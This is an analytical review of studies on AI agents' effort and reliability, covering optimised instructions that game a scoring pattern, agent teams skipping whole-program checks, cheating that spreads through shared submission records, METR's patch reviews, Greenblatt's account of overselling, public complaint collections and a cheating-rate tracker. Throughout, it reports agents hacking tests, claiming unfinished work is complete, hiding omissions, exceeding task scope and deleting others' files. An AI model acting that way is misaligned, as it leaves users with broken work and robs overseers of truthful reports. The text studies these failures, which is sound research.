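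### Full marks without the work

Malenfant then used an automatic procedure called GEPA to improve the agents' instructions. The model reviews samples of its own play with their scores and proposes new instructions, and GEPA keeps those that score better. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which the model queried fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

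In the original version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The agents found this pattern, which was never stated to them but could be inferred from scores across many rounds. All three sets of instructions that GEPA produced for Muse told the agents to avoid the most valuable option and choose the next most valuable. An agent that does this doesn't need to query and can also collect the local reward, so it can earn up to 1.00, compared with 0.55 for a team that queries and warns. Better formatting may also explain part of the rise in success, because fewer than half of Muse's original responses followed the game's required format.

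Malenfant next froze the instructions and changed which option was unsafe. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which the team succeeded.

| Instructions | Most valuable option unsafe | Unsafe option unrelated to value | Least valuable option unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, original | 22.2 | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| Muse, optimised | 100.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Opus, optimised, always queries | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
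| Opus, optimised, almost never queries (two sets) | 100.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |

When the least valuable option is the unsafe one, the right answer is the most valuable option, so an agent needs no information from its partner. Muse's optimised instructions told it to avoid the most valuable option, and it failed every time. The CoinRun agent failed in a similar way when it kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved. The final score also reveals little about effort. GEPA produced three sets of instructions for Opus that all scored 100%, but only one relied on doing the work.

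Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, trains on sets of rounds that look identical to the agent but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can succeed in all of them. A query earns credit only if it improves the result in every version. With these instructions, Muse queried every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game, but it also queried unnecessarily. In the version where the least valuable option is unsafe, only 7.3% of its queries led to a better result than the best alternative without a query. CREDIT thus preserved the effort the designer intended, even when it achieved nothing. It also requires the designer to construct the matching rounds, which is much easier in a game than in a firm's accounting software.

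### Checks that fall between the team's tasks

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of ordinary Claude models that share an assignment but were not trained on a shared reward. The experiments therefore test whether dividing the work is enough to reduce effort. In one task, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. The agents are told that the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

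The two goals conflict, so agents have to choose which one to sacrifice. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treating the 27 needed for the first goal would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. Within the budget, the program can treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

One experiment compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the job among eight coders. The team's program caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agent's with every model tried. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models do not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five,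 at 3 points.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Coders tended to stay within their assigned module, even after seeing a problem they would have fixed if working alone. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present.

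In a regression across models, a single agent's program caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team's. The difference shrank to 18.4 points when the regression controlled for testing, to 16.8 when it also controlled for noticing harm, and to 3.9 when it also controlled for attempts at a fix. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the difference, and attempts at a fix account for most of that.

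This is strong evidence of an association, but the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random. A team that had already decided to put patients first might both attempt more fixes and build a more cautious program. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each positive label with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

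The interventions give better evidence about cause. Asking coders to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped with most models. It helped most reliably to combine a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document barely changed how often anyone tested the whole program, so it seems to have worked differently from the safety lead, by making the coders more cautious within their own modules.

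This study comes closest of the team studies to the invoice case. Testing the complete program is effort in the ordinary sense, and the team's finished code does not show whether anyone did it. But the problem seems to come from how the work was assigned, since the coders lost nothing by checking and did not share a reward. If the firm gives one agent the date code and another the export, each may finish its part correctly while nobody runs an invoice through both. Assigning that test to an agent would be a simple remedy, provided the agent can recognise the problem.

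### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Members of a team also learn from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test that every correct program failed. The rules forbade special cases for the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

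Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record but not the sentence. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated.

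Vaid emphasises the label "accepted", which agents could take as permission. In one experiment, adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. But other agents can also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that honest code cannot, which may matter more. In another experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no label. Rejection also gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

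The effect was partly local. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours and no submission carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But among agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

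Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested seven models in 420 teams and found a much smaller peer effect than Vaid's experiments did. On average, 66.2% of agents cheated with a cheating peer, 62.9% with a silent one and 55.7% with an honest one. Most of the models cheated nearly always or never, which left little room for an effect. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time and never opened its peer's message. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the clearest exception, cheating 98.3% of the time with a cheating peer, 78.3% with a silent one and 45.0% with an honest one. The large effects in Vaid's experiments may therefore be typical of models that rarely cheat alone but can be induced to.

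These experiments concern reward hacking far more than hidden effort. Each agent's own submission was accepted or rejected, so there was no joint reward to free-ride on, and an honest agent could not have passed the test by working harder. The experiments still show how one faulty measure can affect agents other than the one that first exploits it. If the firm kept a record of accepted repairs and one repair special-cased the test dates, later agents could copy the method.

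A warning from an honest agent helped most when it came before the cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they had seen was unlabelled, compared with 82% if it was labelled as accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the invoice program, those tests would have to include an export.

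## What is observed in deployed systems

In the experiments on effort and on teams, researchers controlled the conditions and could rerun a task to see what changed, but customers of a deployed agent rarely can. The developer may change the model, its settings or its instructions from week to week, and customers see only the resulting work. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were in this position in early 2026, and both they and the company published detailed accounts.

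### A change in effort that users could not see

In March 2026, heavy users of Claude Code began to complain that it had become careless. The most detailed complaint analyzed one engineer's logs. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the analysis appears to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. A copy on GitHub, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), opens with a note that Claude produced the analysis from the poster's own data.

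The logs cover 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. They record what the agent did before each edit.

| | 30 January – 12 February | 13 February – 7 March | 8 – 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

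In the earliest period, the agent typically read the file it was about to change, then related files and tests, and searched for other uses of the same code. By March it often read only one file before editing it. In the invoice case, an agent working this way could miss the export module entirely.

Another statistic in the analysis is weaker. The engineer wrote a script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" and forced the agent to continue. The script triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then. But the engineer added each phrase after a specific incident, so the earlier count of zero is little evidence of how the agent used to behave.

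Users could not check the reasoning directly, because Claude Code stopped displaying it during the same weeks. The share of reasoning blocks with hidden content rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 100% on 12 March. The log analysis therefore estimated the reasoning's length from a coded signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, the signature correlated with reasoning length at 0.97. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and about 600 after 12 March.

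Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and that Claude might have misread transcripts in which the reasoning was merely absent. His objection weakens the claim that hiding the reasoning lowered quality, but it does not affect the counts of file reads, which come from logged tool calls.

Cherny also gave dates for the two design changes that could have shortened the reasoning. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think, arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 on 9 February, and the lower default effort followed in early March. He said that a dialog had told users about the new default and let them opt out, but many users disputed this. One replied that they learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

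### What the dates can attribute

In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to the lower default, a bug and an instruction to write less. The table also lists the two other changes from the same months.

| Start (2026) | Change | End |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 launches and decides how long to think | – |
| 5–12 March | Claude Code stops displaying the reasoning | – |
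| 4 March (3 March according to Cherny) | Default effort falls from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March | A fault deletes earlier reasoning in some sessions | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction limits how much the model writes | 20 April |

The lower default came too late to explain most of the fall in reading. Reads per edit were 6.3 in the week of 2 February, 5.2 in the next week, 2.8 in the week of 16 February and 3.2 in the last week of the month. So about three quarters of the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 happened before Anthropic lowered the default. The change may have contributed to the rest of the fall, and to the increase in interruptions after 8 March. But the estimated length of the reasoning gives little support even for this, since it rose from about 560 characters in the first five days of March to about 600 after the 12th.

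Neither the fault that deleted reasoning nor the instruction to write less can have contributed to the fall from 6.6 to 2.0. The fault began three days after the last period in the comparison ended, and the instruction came two weeks after the last log.

Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, but it arrived together with a new model, so their effects can't be separated using the logs. Anthropic does not list adaptive thinking among the causes. The engineer also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running between five and ten or more in March, across ten projects. The early baseline also rests on little data. The percentages in the analysis imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and about 14,900 in the last. The final days of January averaged 21.8 reads per edit, more than three times the figure for the following week. Older logs might have shown what was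 normal, but Claude had deleted most of January's.

The logs show that this engineer's agents read much less before editing, but they don't show why. Experiments that run the same tasks at several effort settings are better evidence that lower effort reduces accuracy.

Anthropic had better evidence than dates for the fault and the writing limit. The fault affected sessions that a user resumed after more than an hour. From then on, the software discarded all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn, so the agent no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. For the writing limit, Anthropic removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and compared the scores. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

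Anthropic had every log and its own test suite, but it still observed its product's performance only partly. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. Its tests of medium effort had found only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. The fault passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and two unrelated internal experiments helped hide it. The writing limit passed several weeks of testing, and the 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations.

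Low effort, lost reasoning and an instruction to be brief can all look like laziness to a customer, but they need different repairs, and raising the effort setting would have fixed only the first. Nolan quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to the maximum and still found the agent "extremely sloppy". The default effort setting can't explain his experience, but the fault that lost reasoning might, since he was complaining about the two weeks before his post and Nolan's article appeared on 14 April, four days after the repair.

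The dates are not evidence of a motive either. Nolan reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power, but a company spokesperson said it does not degrade its models to serve demand. Anthropic said it lowered the default because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Either motive would lead to the same setting. Anthropic also added notices and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium, so the default largely determined how much effort customers got.

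### Passing tests and acceptable work

Logs record how an agent worked but not whether the result was good enough. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes it accepts, are best placed to judge a patch. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares maintainers' judgment with the score from SWE-bench Verified. This widely used benchmark consists of real programming problems and uses automated tests to decide whether a patch passes.

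Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that the share varied by model, from half to two thirds.

Maintainers disagree with one another and reject some good work, so METR also had them review human-written patches and used those decisions as a baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 80% of the human patches and 40% of an agent's test-passing patches, the adjusted acceptance rate would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches would be rejected. As a share of all attempted tasks, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below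 the automated score, according to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*.

The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure of the core functionality. A patch that passes the tests but doesn't do what the task asked falls short of the stated objective. A patch with poor style may violate only preferences that the maintainers never wrote into the task. The figure of one half counts both kinds of rejection, so it combines specification gaps with cases where the task itself was incompletely specified.

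The rejection rate also doesn't measure reward hacking, because an agent that had never learned a project's conventions could get many of the same rejections without hacking anything. METR adds that the agents had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor would, so it does not present the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may do better.

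OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also reject solutions that work, because the tests attached to a real repair were written to check that particular repair. A benchmark score can therefore be too low for some models as well as too high. Knowing this does little to help the firm with the invoice program decide whether to trust a patch that passed.

### An account of overselling

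Maintainers knew to look for faults, but an agent's ordinary user may have only the agent's own report that the job is done. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes this situation in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), which is based mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It didn't add any interruption points or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its final message, the agent described the old versions as kept for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

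He reports the same pattern on many large jobs. The agents skipped the parts that were difficult and hard to check automatically, then listed everything they had done in a way that implied the job was complete. They wrote narrow tests that were likely to pass and tended to avoid testing a whole program end to end, even when he asked them to. One agent setting up new computers ran a script that printed errors, then reported the task as done.

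Greenblatt thinks the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade. If graders reward work that looks complete, training will favour agents that skip the risky parts and don't mention it. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking", and suspects that it consists of many separate habits that scored well in training, with no single goal behind them. He does not believe that the models intend sabotage. He suggests that a length penalty or the risk of truncation may cause models to stop early, since Opus 4.5 often declared a job finished just before it ran out of context. These explanations fit what the training experiments found about human raters and length penalties. However, he infers them from behaviour, and the essay does not compare models trained with different graders.

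Lack of ability could also explain these failures. A long job with vague requirements is difficult, and an agent may lose track of what it has left out. Greenblatt's agents usually admitted the omission as soon as he asked, so the information was available to them. But a pointed question tells the agent where to look, and an agent might answer it correctly while being bad at noticing problems unprompted. Greenblatt says that in many of his examples he can't tell how much is misalignment and how much is inability, and he attributes some of the weak testing to poor engineering judgment. He also puts little weight on the agents' own explanations of why they stopped.

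Other evidence gives less reason to rely on agents' own accounts of what they did. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models which had attempted to cheat did not consistently admit it when asked. Even when they described what they had done, they often called it permitted, though this may sometimes have been an honest misunderstanding. *Agents of Chaos*, which gave twenty researchers access to agents for two weeks, describes several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

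Greenblatt tried to fix the problem by giving the agents a checklist and a program that let them stop only after they declared the checklist complete. They sometimes declared it complete when it wasn't. Adding a second agent as a reviewer helped more, but some reviewers believed the first agent's account of its work. Where the problems were worst, Greenblatt's impression, which he did not measure, was that a combination of hand-tailored instructions and reviews resolved roughly 80% of one aspect and 50% of another.

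He stresses that his use of the models is unusual. He gives them very hard tasks, lets them run for a long time without supervision, and often has no automatic way to check the result. He expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person watching. He saw much more outright cheating with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, and on some kinds of task Opus 4.6 cheated in well over half of the attempts. But he had also begun to give it tasks that make cheating more likely, which shows how hard it is to generalise from his observations.

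He gave about a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost eliminated. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for the models of April 2027 as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist where even experts disagree about what good work is. If inability were the whole explanation, we would expect a given task to stop causing trouble once models could do it easily. His account also predicts that, among equally difficult tasks, models will do worse on those that are hard to check. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and doing so would be more useful than collecting more anecdotes.

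### Thousands of reports and no rate

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints from people about their agents, posted on GitHub, Hacker News and the forum LessWrong. A language model sorted the complaints into categories, and a complaint can belong to more than one. The largest category, at 43.4%, is overeagerness, in which an agent tries to finish its task by going beyond what the user allowed. Destructive actions account for 17.2%, reward hacking for 6.0% (217 complaints), and tampering with tests for 1.2%.

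The accompanying essay, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes the collection as over three thousand examples of reward hacking, which is true only if the term is used very broadly, to include overeagerness. The essay attributes the behavior to training that rewards finishing a task more than respecting the safeguards around it. This would be a distortion in the economists' sense, but the reports contain no information about how the models were trained.

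The project describes its collection as "Reports, not verified events", and how it gathers the reports matters more than how many it has. People post when something surprises or angers them, so the collection has no count of the jobs that went well. Programmers write most GitHub issues, and do so to report faults. An increase in reports over time could come from worse agents or from more users. The classifier also makes errors, even though the published set includes only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9.

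Users can report only what they notice, which is the most serious bias for specification gaps. A user whose folder is deleted by an agent complains the same day, but the firm with the invoice program would have nothing to report until it tried to export an invoice dated 29 February. The project's published categories also don't include one for unfinished work, so a case like Greenblatt's conversion would have to go under another heading. The low share of reward hacking may therefore reflect the difficulty of noticing it as much as its rarity.

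About 79% of the reports describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe or irreversible harm. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is narrower, listing 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of these, agents both exceeded the task's scope and engaged in some form of concealment. A curated list is better evidence that each event happened, but it doesn't provide a rate either.

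### How much cheating varies between models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios, which are built around ordinary tasks, and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists as forms of cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and then finished without filing a report.

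| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But noise can't plausibly explain the difference between 4% and 50%. Models from a single developer also differ widely, with Google's ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. Because the scores are averages, they don't show which scenarios the cheating happened in. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

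This spread in the tracker's results shows that models need not game their tasks often, even if reward hacking is inevitable under any training method, as Wang and Huang claim. AISI similarly concluded from its own cybersecurity tests that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Developers evidently have a good deal of control over how often their models cheat in recognisable ways.

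A weaker version of the claim still holds. None of the models in the table has a rate of zero, and AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. Wang and Huang's theorem also concerns how a system divides its effort, which is less visible than cheating and can be almost ideal in one system and badly distorted in another. Both low and high rates on the tracker are compatible with the theorem.

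Low rates might also reflect cheating that is harder to recognise. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, argues that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways. Some of the strongest models in Gray Swan's ranking cheated least, so cheating there does not simply rise with capability, but a model could cheat less often and in more sophisticated ways. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. Efroni therefore plants loopholes whose use a program can detect with certainty. The resulting count is reliable for those loopholes but excludes any that the model finds for itself.

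Cheating rates also depend on the test conditions. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, so a rate measured on single agents may be far too low for a team. Even at 0.8%, a firm that ran 10,000 jobs like Gray Swan's scenarios would have about 80 with cheating. But Gray Swan designed those scenarios to make cheating possible, so the rate in routine work could be much lower.

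Agents that rarely cheat can still leave work unfinished. For example, an agent might repair the date code, never open the export module, and truthfully report that the visible tests pass. This would probably not count as cheating.
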